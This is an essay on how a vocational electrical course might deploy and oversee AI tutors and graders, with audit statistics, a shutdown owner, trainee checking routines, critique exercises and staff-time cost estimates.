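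| An undetected error could cost a lot | Full review: marks for lab reports | Human-only judgement: the practical test |

The weekly sheets have definite answers. A circuit solver can confirm that two 12-ohm lamps in parallel draw 4 amperes from a 24-volt supply. If the software wrongly rejects "4 amps", the trainee loses a few minutes.

No solver can check whether the tutor explained parallel circuits well, and staff do not have time to read every conversation. A poor explanation usually does limited harm, so instructors can read a sample and look for patterns.

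An undeserved mark on a lab report can help a student get a certificate they haven't earned. An instructor can read a report in a few minutes and compare its meter readings with the known values for that circuit, so it is practical to review every report.

The practical test is harder to check afterwards. To check a camera system's assessment, an examiner would have to watch a recording of the whole test, which might not show whether the trainee first tried the voltage tester on a live source to make sure it worked. An examiner in the room sees more in the same time and can stop a dangerous action.

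One tool can need more than one kind of check. If a trainee in the workshop asks the tutor which breaker isolates the motor in front of them, a wrong answer could kill, and nobody can review it before the trainee acts. The tutor should refer such questions to an instructor. It may not recognise all of them, so the workshop also needs a rule that nobody works on equipment based only on the tutor's answer.

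### Before the course opens

Instructors start by approving the documents the tutor may use, such as current equipment manuals, local wiring rules and the course's own worked solutions. They remove old editions so that the tutor doesn't quote them. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025), a study of physics exercises, warns that chatbots without access to course materials may produce practice problems that don't fit the course, contradict themselves or come with wrong solutions. If trainees can ask for extra problems, the tutor should take them from an approved set or run each one through the solver first.

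Instructors then need to test the AI tutor on answers like those trainees will give. For each of 12 exercises, they write four answers: a right answer by the standard method, a right answer by an unusual method, an answer with a common mistake, and a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. They enter each answer five times, because the tutor's replies vary. Reading all 240 replies takes eight hours at two minutes each.

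*EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had configured, lists failures to look for. A tutor may miss an error, mark a right answer wrong, pitch an explanation at the wrong level, or start teaching a procedure before asking what the student has tried. This course would also check for unsafe advice about live equipment.

The numbers in each exercise also need checking. Imran and Bulathwela recommend choosing them so that a common mistake does not lead to the right answer. With a 1-ohm resistor, for example, a trainee who multiplies voltage by resistance to find the current gets the same figure as one who correctly divides.

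To test the AI grader, two instructors separately mark 30 of last year's lab reports without seeing its marks. At 12 minutes a report, this takes 12 hours of staff time. Sapkota and Murshed point out that human markers revise the mark scheme when unexpected answers appear, compare borderline scripts with one another and audit the final marks. Simple AI graders often mark each answer in isolation, so instructors still have to do this work.

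Where possible, courses should use a solver or simulator to determine whether an answer is right, or unit tests (short programs that check what a piece of code returns) if the answer is code. *AITEE* (2025) describes an electrical engineering tutor that takes voltages and currents from a circuit simulation, though only when the task gives specific values. An LLM still writes the explanations in such tutors, including Luo and colleagues' tutor, so instructors have to keep checking samples of the explanations even when they trust the numbers.

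### While the course runs

For each lab report, the instructor records a mark and a reason before the software reveals the AI's mark and draft comments. This order should reduce anchoring. The instructor then decides the final mark and edits the comments. Because an instructor reads every report, this course needs no confidence threshold.

The software records the AI's mark, the instructor's first mark, the final mark and the reason for any change. It also records the versions of the model, prompt, mark scheme and source documents. If staff later discover that the grader misreads a certain type of graph, they can use these records to find every report it marked with the same versions.

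Trainees receive provisional marks and have a week to question them. If a trainee does, an instructor who hasn't seen the earlier marks grades the report again. If the appeal reveals a fault in the grader or the mark scheme, staff check everyone's reports for the same problem.

The tutor's records can show instructors what trainees find difficult. *WIP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor for an undergraduate circuit analysis course that collects data on students' questions and summarises it for the instructor. Students reported being satisfied in 90.9 percent of responses, but they may not have noticed the tutor's errors. In the illustrative course, instructors read 30 randomly chosen conversations a week.

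### What a clean audit can prove

Suppose instructors re-mark a random sample of n pieces of work and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If all 60 samples are clean, the bound is 3 ÷ 60, or about 5 percent. At that rate, about 70 of the 1,440 weekly sheets would carry a wrong verdict. The true rate may be much lower, but 60 samples are too few to show that. All 60 would be clean 55 percent of the time if the error rate were 1 percent, and still 9 percent of the time if it were 4 percent.

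The calculation assumes that the auditor detects every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of LLM judgements about teaching videos, experts caught only 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct judgements. If an auditor finds a share d of the errors, the bound rises to about 3 ÷ (n × d).

| Samples with no error found | Upper bound if the auditor finds every error | Upper bound if the auditor finds 44 percent |
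|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 50% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 11% |
| 144 | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.3% |

An instructor who re-marks a circuit calculation should do better than an expert judging a video. Staff can estimate their detection rate by planting known errors in the sample.

The sample must also be random. If instructors check the first 12 sheets handed in each week, they will mostly see the work of punctual trainees. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely throughout the course. If one wrong reference solution causes errors in all 120 sheets in week seven, a sample from the first six weeks will miss it, but checking even a few sheets from every week would probably reveal it.

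Checking 12 sheets a week gives 144 by the end of the course, but the first week's sample is too small to show much, so it makes sense to check more sheets early and fewer later. Staff should fix the sample size in advance, because anyone who keeps sampling until they get a clean run will eventually get one. If they find one error in 60 sheets, the upper bound on the error rate is about 8 percent.

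The formula gives too high a bound when the sample covers much of the work. If a check of 60 lab reports from a set of 120 finds no wrong marks, the bound is four wrong marks in the whole set, or 3.3 percent, instead of 5 percent. Four could still be too many if they all pass reports that should have failed.

### Updates, stopping and fallback

A new version of a model can remove old errors and make the remaining ones harder to see. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe a power engineering course at Georgia Tech in which students had to find the errors in ChatGPT's solutions. In autumn 2023, GPT-4's solution to a problem about power factor (how efficiently a circuit uses the current it draws) contained nearly a dozen significant errors. In spring 2025, o1's solution to a similar problem contained three, including a subtle flaw in its basic strategy. The later o3 got both problems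 essentially right but still struggled to write the equations for power flow in a network.

Staff should repeat the tests after any change to the model, the prompt or the source documents, and replace exercises that have become too easy to reveal anything. The 30 lab reports already have human marks, so running them again takes little time. Reading another 240 tutor replies takes eight hours. If the provider doesn't announce its updates, a short weekly test can give some warning.

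The course also needs a named person who can switch off the tool without asking permission, and a deputy for when that person is away. One wrong piece of advice about isolating equipment is enough reason to stop the tutor. For the weekly sheets, staff could stop automatic checking if they find two or more wrong verdicts in a sample of 60. This rule would trigger about 81 percent of the time if the error rate were 5 percent, and about 12 percent if it were 1 percent.

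Texas has a similar rule for its school tests. According to a statement from the Texas Education Agency in the Austin Chronicle, if its automated scoring engine doesn't match human scoring well enough, the agency pauses scoring, has the engine reprogrammed and rescores all affected answers. In the same article, the researcher DeMatthews worries that people will stop checking over time. Scheduling each audit in the staff calendar is a simple way to guard against that.

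A tool may also fail to respond at all. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* describes online training in which 15.7 percent of requests for LLM feedback failed. Trainees in this course can fall back on printed worked solutions and a weekly hour with an instructor. If the AI grader failed, instructors would only have to write the comments themselves, because they already read and mark every lab report.

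### A checking routine for trainees

Trainees use the AI tutor when no instructor is watching, so they need a routine of their own:

1. Attempt the problem before asking the tutor.
2. Estimate roughly what the answer should be.
3. Check the units, then try a limiting case, in which one quantity becomes very large or very small.
4. Look up any rating, limit or rule in the current manual.
5. Explain the result to someone without looking at the screen.

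The middle steps are ordinary scientific practice. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) lists dimensional analysis (checking that units agree), order-of-magnitude estimates and limiting cases among the ways physicists evaluate their own and others' work.

Suppose the tutor treats the two parallel lamps as a series circuit and gives the supply current as 1 ampere instead of 4. Only some of the checks reveal the error.

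| Check | Applied to the answer of 1 ampere | Error found? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | One lamp alone draws 2 amperes, so two must draw more | Yes |
| Units | 24 volts ÷ 24 ohms gives amperes, as it should | No |
| Limiting case | Without the second lamp, the first should still draw 2 amperes, but the series calculation gives almost none | Yes |
| Manual | The manual lists a suitable cable for 1 ampere | No |

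Unit checks do catch other errors, such as multiplying volts by ohms to get a current. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) describes dimensional analysis as a way for students to catch some of their mistakes. Trainees can try limiting cases in Luo and colleagues' circuit tutor by changing a resistance, the battery voltage or a switch and seeing the effect before they answer.

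The manual is most useful for checking facts. Shoufan and Esmaeil suggest that students often report invented facts and references because these are easy to look up, while flawed reasoning goes unnoticed without subject knowledge. For example, if a trainee looks up a cable size using the wrong current, the manual's table won't reveal the mistake, even though the table is correct.

Trainees who attempt a problem before seeing the AI tutor's answer have something to compare it with. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) uses this order in a data science exercise, where students write a hint for a wrong solution, then read an AI-generated hint and revise their own. Matching answers can still both be wrong, though. One student at Georgia Tech solved the power factor problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and didn't know how to continue.

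The final explanation shows whether the trainee understands the result well enough to judge it. *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026) found that students could validate an AI solution mainly when they could use physics and mathematics to examine its reasoning. A trainee who can't explain why each lamp draws 2 amperes should take the problem to an instructor, even if every other check has passed.

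### Practising on wrong solutions

Some engineering courses now have students critique AI-generated solutions. *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) describes one such project, presented to the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE). On each of two midterm exams, 24 students in a strength of materials course at Penn State Brandywine solved two problems themselves and critiqued AI solutions to two others. Each half of the class solved the problems that the other half critiqued.

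Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the solutions from prompts that asked for different levels of correctness, such as "85% correct". Students did not know how good each solution was and had to identify any errors, explain the correct reasoning and give the right solution or approach. Critiques averaged 21.15 points out of 25, compared with 19.1 for problems students solved themselves. Rape suggests that critiquing a solution helps weaker students begin a problem they couldn't start alone.

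These scores don't show that students became better at detecting errors. The two types of question test different things, and the project didn't measure detection before and after practice. On one of the eight problems, Claude's solution had more fundamental flaws than Rape had intended. That was the only problem on which critiques scored lower, at 18 points compared with 21.25. With about 12 students per version, the lower score could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the higher average as evidence of skill at finding serious errors.

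The project also shows why an instructor should write the answer key. Claude listed the errors it had put into each solution, but its list for a rigid beam held by a pin and two rods is unreliable. One "error" is its correction with every sign reversed, so the two equations are equivalent. In another entry, Claude correctly identified a wrong formula for the area of a rod but said it made the stress too large, when it made the stress too small. In the last, Claude required both rods to stretch equally, although the rod farther from the pin stretches more as the beam turns.

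### Does practice improve detection?

The closest evidence comes from a physics laboratory course. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups of three students. For about half an hour, 15 groups solved a problem about a rolling sphere, while the other nine critiqued an AI solution to it, guided by 15 questions. All groups then evaluated an AI solution to a related but harder problem.

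Several groups that had practised critique noticed real weaknesses, such as a missing numerical calculation and a symbol that the solution never clearly defined. Many groups that had only solved a problem accepted the polished answer with little sign of checking it, and several others criticised it because of their own misconceptions. The researchers call the comparison exploratory. They assigned whole lab sections to each activity and described patterns in the answers instead of testing a detection rate.

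A short lesson on how LLMs fail may also help. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier. When a suggested prompt left out important information, workshop pupils accepted it 51.5 percent of the time and the others 66.7 percent. Workshop pupils who accepted such a prompt also asked a follow-up question about twice as often as the others who did. Timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the later session, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

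*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) notes that teaching people where an LLM tends to fail has had limited reported success in reducing over-reliance, and attributes this partly to how researchers measured success.

Critique exercises have not clearly improved exam results either. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, ran a randomised experiment with 220 students in an algorithms course. For one exercise in each homework assignment, half the students solved a hard problem and the rest evaluated ChatGPT's attempt at it. The groups switched halfway through the course. Their exam scores did not differ significantly, so replacing some problems with critiques brought no measurable gain, though it also caused no broad loss. The exams did not test how well students detect AI errors.

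Research from before and after the arrival of LLMs suggests that studying worked examples with errors in them helps people learn the subject slightly better. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined results from 42 papers and found an average gain of 0.136 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average learner from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Learners gained more when they were prompted to explain the errors or were given explanations.

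A course needs to test whether students can find errors, because their confidence does not show that they can. In *Using a Generative AI Assignment to Promote Verification and Conceptual Understanding*, DeSimone (2026) had statics students correct ChatGPT's diagrams of the internal forces in beams. Their average confidence in finding and communicating errors rose from 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5, but DeSimone did not measure whether they found more errors. The lessons and exam preparation they continued with in the meantime could also have raised their confidence.

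### Designing the exercises

The illustrative course replaces one calculation every second week with an AI solution for trainees to critique. They do the critique only after ordinary homework on the topic, as in DeSimone's course, because they need some knowledge to judge the solution. They mark the first wrong line, explain why it is wrong, and correct it, following suggestions by Dickey and colleagues. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a research summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, recommends similar questions and warns against tasks that overwhelm novices.

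Some of the solutions that trainees check must be right, or trainees will learn to reject everything. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends a mix of correct answers, obvious errors, subtle errors and answers that are right for the wrong reason. It also recommends giving students independent ways to check an answer, such as tests, documentation and measurements. In an electrical course, trainees could build the circuit and measure the current at a safe voltage.

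After trainees check a solution from the tool, the instructor should reveal the right answer. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received no feedback were less readily persuaded by false claims than by true ones, but they trusted an assistant that had made false claims as much as others trusted a helpful one. Trainees may likewise notice something odd in a solution without becoming more careful with the tool.

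Software can produce suitable errors in large numbers. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to put small faults into correct code for 917 students at the University of Auckland. The system showed a faulty version only if the code ran but failed hidden tests, which confirmed the fault was real. A circuit solver could confirm planted errors in the same way. However, the students knew from a warning and failed tests that something was probably wrong, so they practised repairing faults more than noticing them.

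Instructors also need to replace the solutions regularly. In Georgia Tech's 2023 class, 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of GPT-4's errors. In 2025, only 11 of 30 found all three of o1's errors, and seven found none. The problems and classes differed, but practice on an old model's crude errors may not prepare trainees to find a new model's subtle ones.

A college with 120 trainees could test the exercises itself. Half the trainees, chosen at random, would start the critiques in the first six weeks and the rest afterwards. In week six, everyone would judge the same new solutions, half of them wrong. Instructors would then compare how many errors each group found and how many correct solutions it rejected.

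### Which practices have evidence behind them?

| Practice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A solver confirms circuit answers | Tested on textbook problems, with large gains |
| A person judges before seeing the AI's view | Tested in medicine, but not on examiners' marks |
| Random samples of marks go to a person | In large-scale use in Texas, with well-established statistics |
| Trainees critique AI solutions | Early signs of better critique, no gain in exams |
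| Trainees follow the full checking routine | Parts are standard practice, but the whole is untested |
| Staff sort tasks by cost and ease of checking | Reasonable but untested |
| Staff test the tool locally and repeat this after updates | Justified by changing errors, but its effect is untested |
| A named person can stop the tool, and a fallback exists | Reasonable but untested |

Practices that haven't been tested are still necessary. A college doesn't need a trial to justify having an off switch, for example, but it should not assume that the switch will prevent errors.

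### What checking costs

Published estimates of time saved often rest on assumptions about review. *Edhivo* (2026), which describes a grading platform, assumes that an instructor takes five minutes to mark a student's open answers and two and a half to audit the AI's marks, so a class of 30 takes 75 minutes instead of 150. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) estimates savings of 40 to 80 percent with a formula that removes the marking time for every answer the tool marks correctly with high confidence. But instructors don't know which of the confident marks are correct until they check them.

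Staff time accounts for most of the cost of feedback. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) reports that staff spent about 35 hours writing feedback in one operating systems course, plus training time, while an LLM averaged 25 seconds per response. Making the LLM twice as fast would save almost no time if a person still had to read every response.

A course can estimate its own savings with a simple formula:

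minutes saved = N × (m − q × r) − S

The time an AI grader saves is N(m − qr) − S, where N is the number of pieces of work, m is the time to mark one by hand, q is the share that a person reviews, r is the time for each review, and S is the setup time. Suppose a course has 480 lab reports, and each takes 12 minutes to mark by hand, including four minutes for comments. With the AI grader, the instructor still spends eight minutes reading and marking every report, then two minutes comparing marks and editing the draft comments. Setup takes 12 hours, or 720 minutes. The saving is 480 × (12 − 10) − 720 = 240 minutes, or four hours over the whole course.

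The table applies similar assumptions to the other tasks. It allows four minutes to mark each weekly sheet by hand. With the solver, it allows 12 hours for setup, four minutes for each of the 144 sampled sheets, and five minutes for each of 72 sheets that the software can't process. For the tutor, it allows ten hours to approve documents, eight to test replies and 18 to read sampled conversations.

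| Task | Staff hours without the tools | Staff hours with the tools and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly sheets | 96 | 28 |
| Lab reports | 96 | 92 |
| Practical test | 60 | 60 |
| AI tutor | 0 | 36 |
| Total | 252 | 216 |

The solver, which is ordinary software, saves 68 hours of staff time. The AI grader saves four hours, and the tutor adds 36. One model update would add at least eight hours for testing the tutor. A college that wanted only to save staff time should install the solver and leave out the LLMs. The tutor can still be worthwhile if it replaces more than three hours of instructors' question time a week, or if trainees learn more with help in the evening.

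If instructors saw the AI grader's mark first and spent only six minutes on each report, the grader would save 36 hours instead of four. But they might then anchor on its mark when grading work that counts towards a certificate. That risk could be worth taking for practice reports, where a wrong mark does little harm.

Whether the grader saves time also depends on the size of the course. At two minutes saved per report, it must grade 360 reports from 90 trainees to make up for its setup time. A course with 20 trainees would lose more than nine hours by using it. Small colleges that teach the same syllabus could share test answers and marked reports to reduce the setup time, although each would still have to check the tool against its own equipment and local rules.
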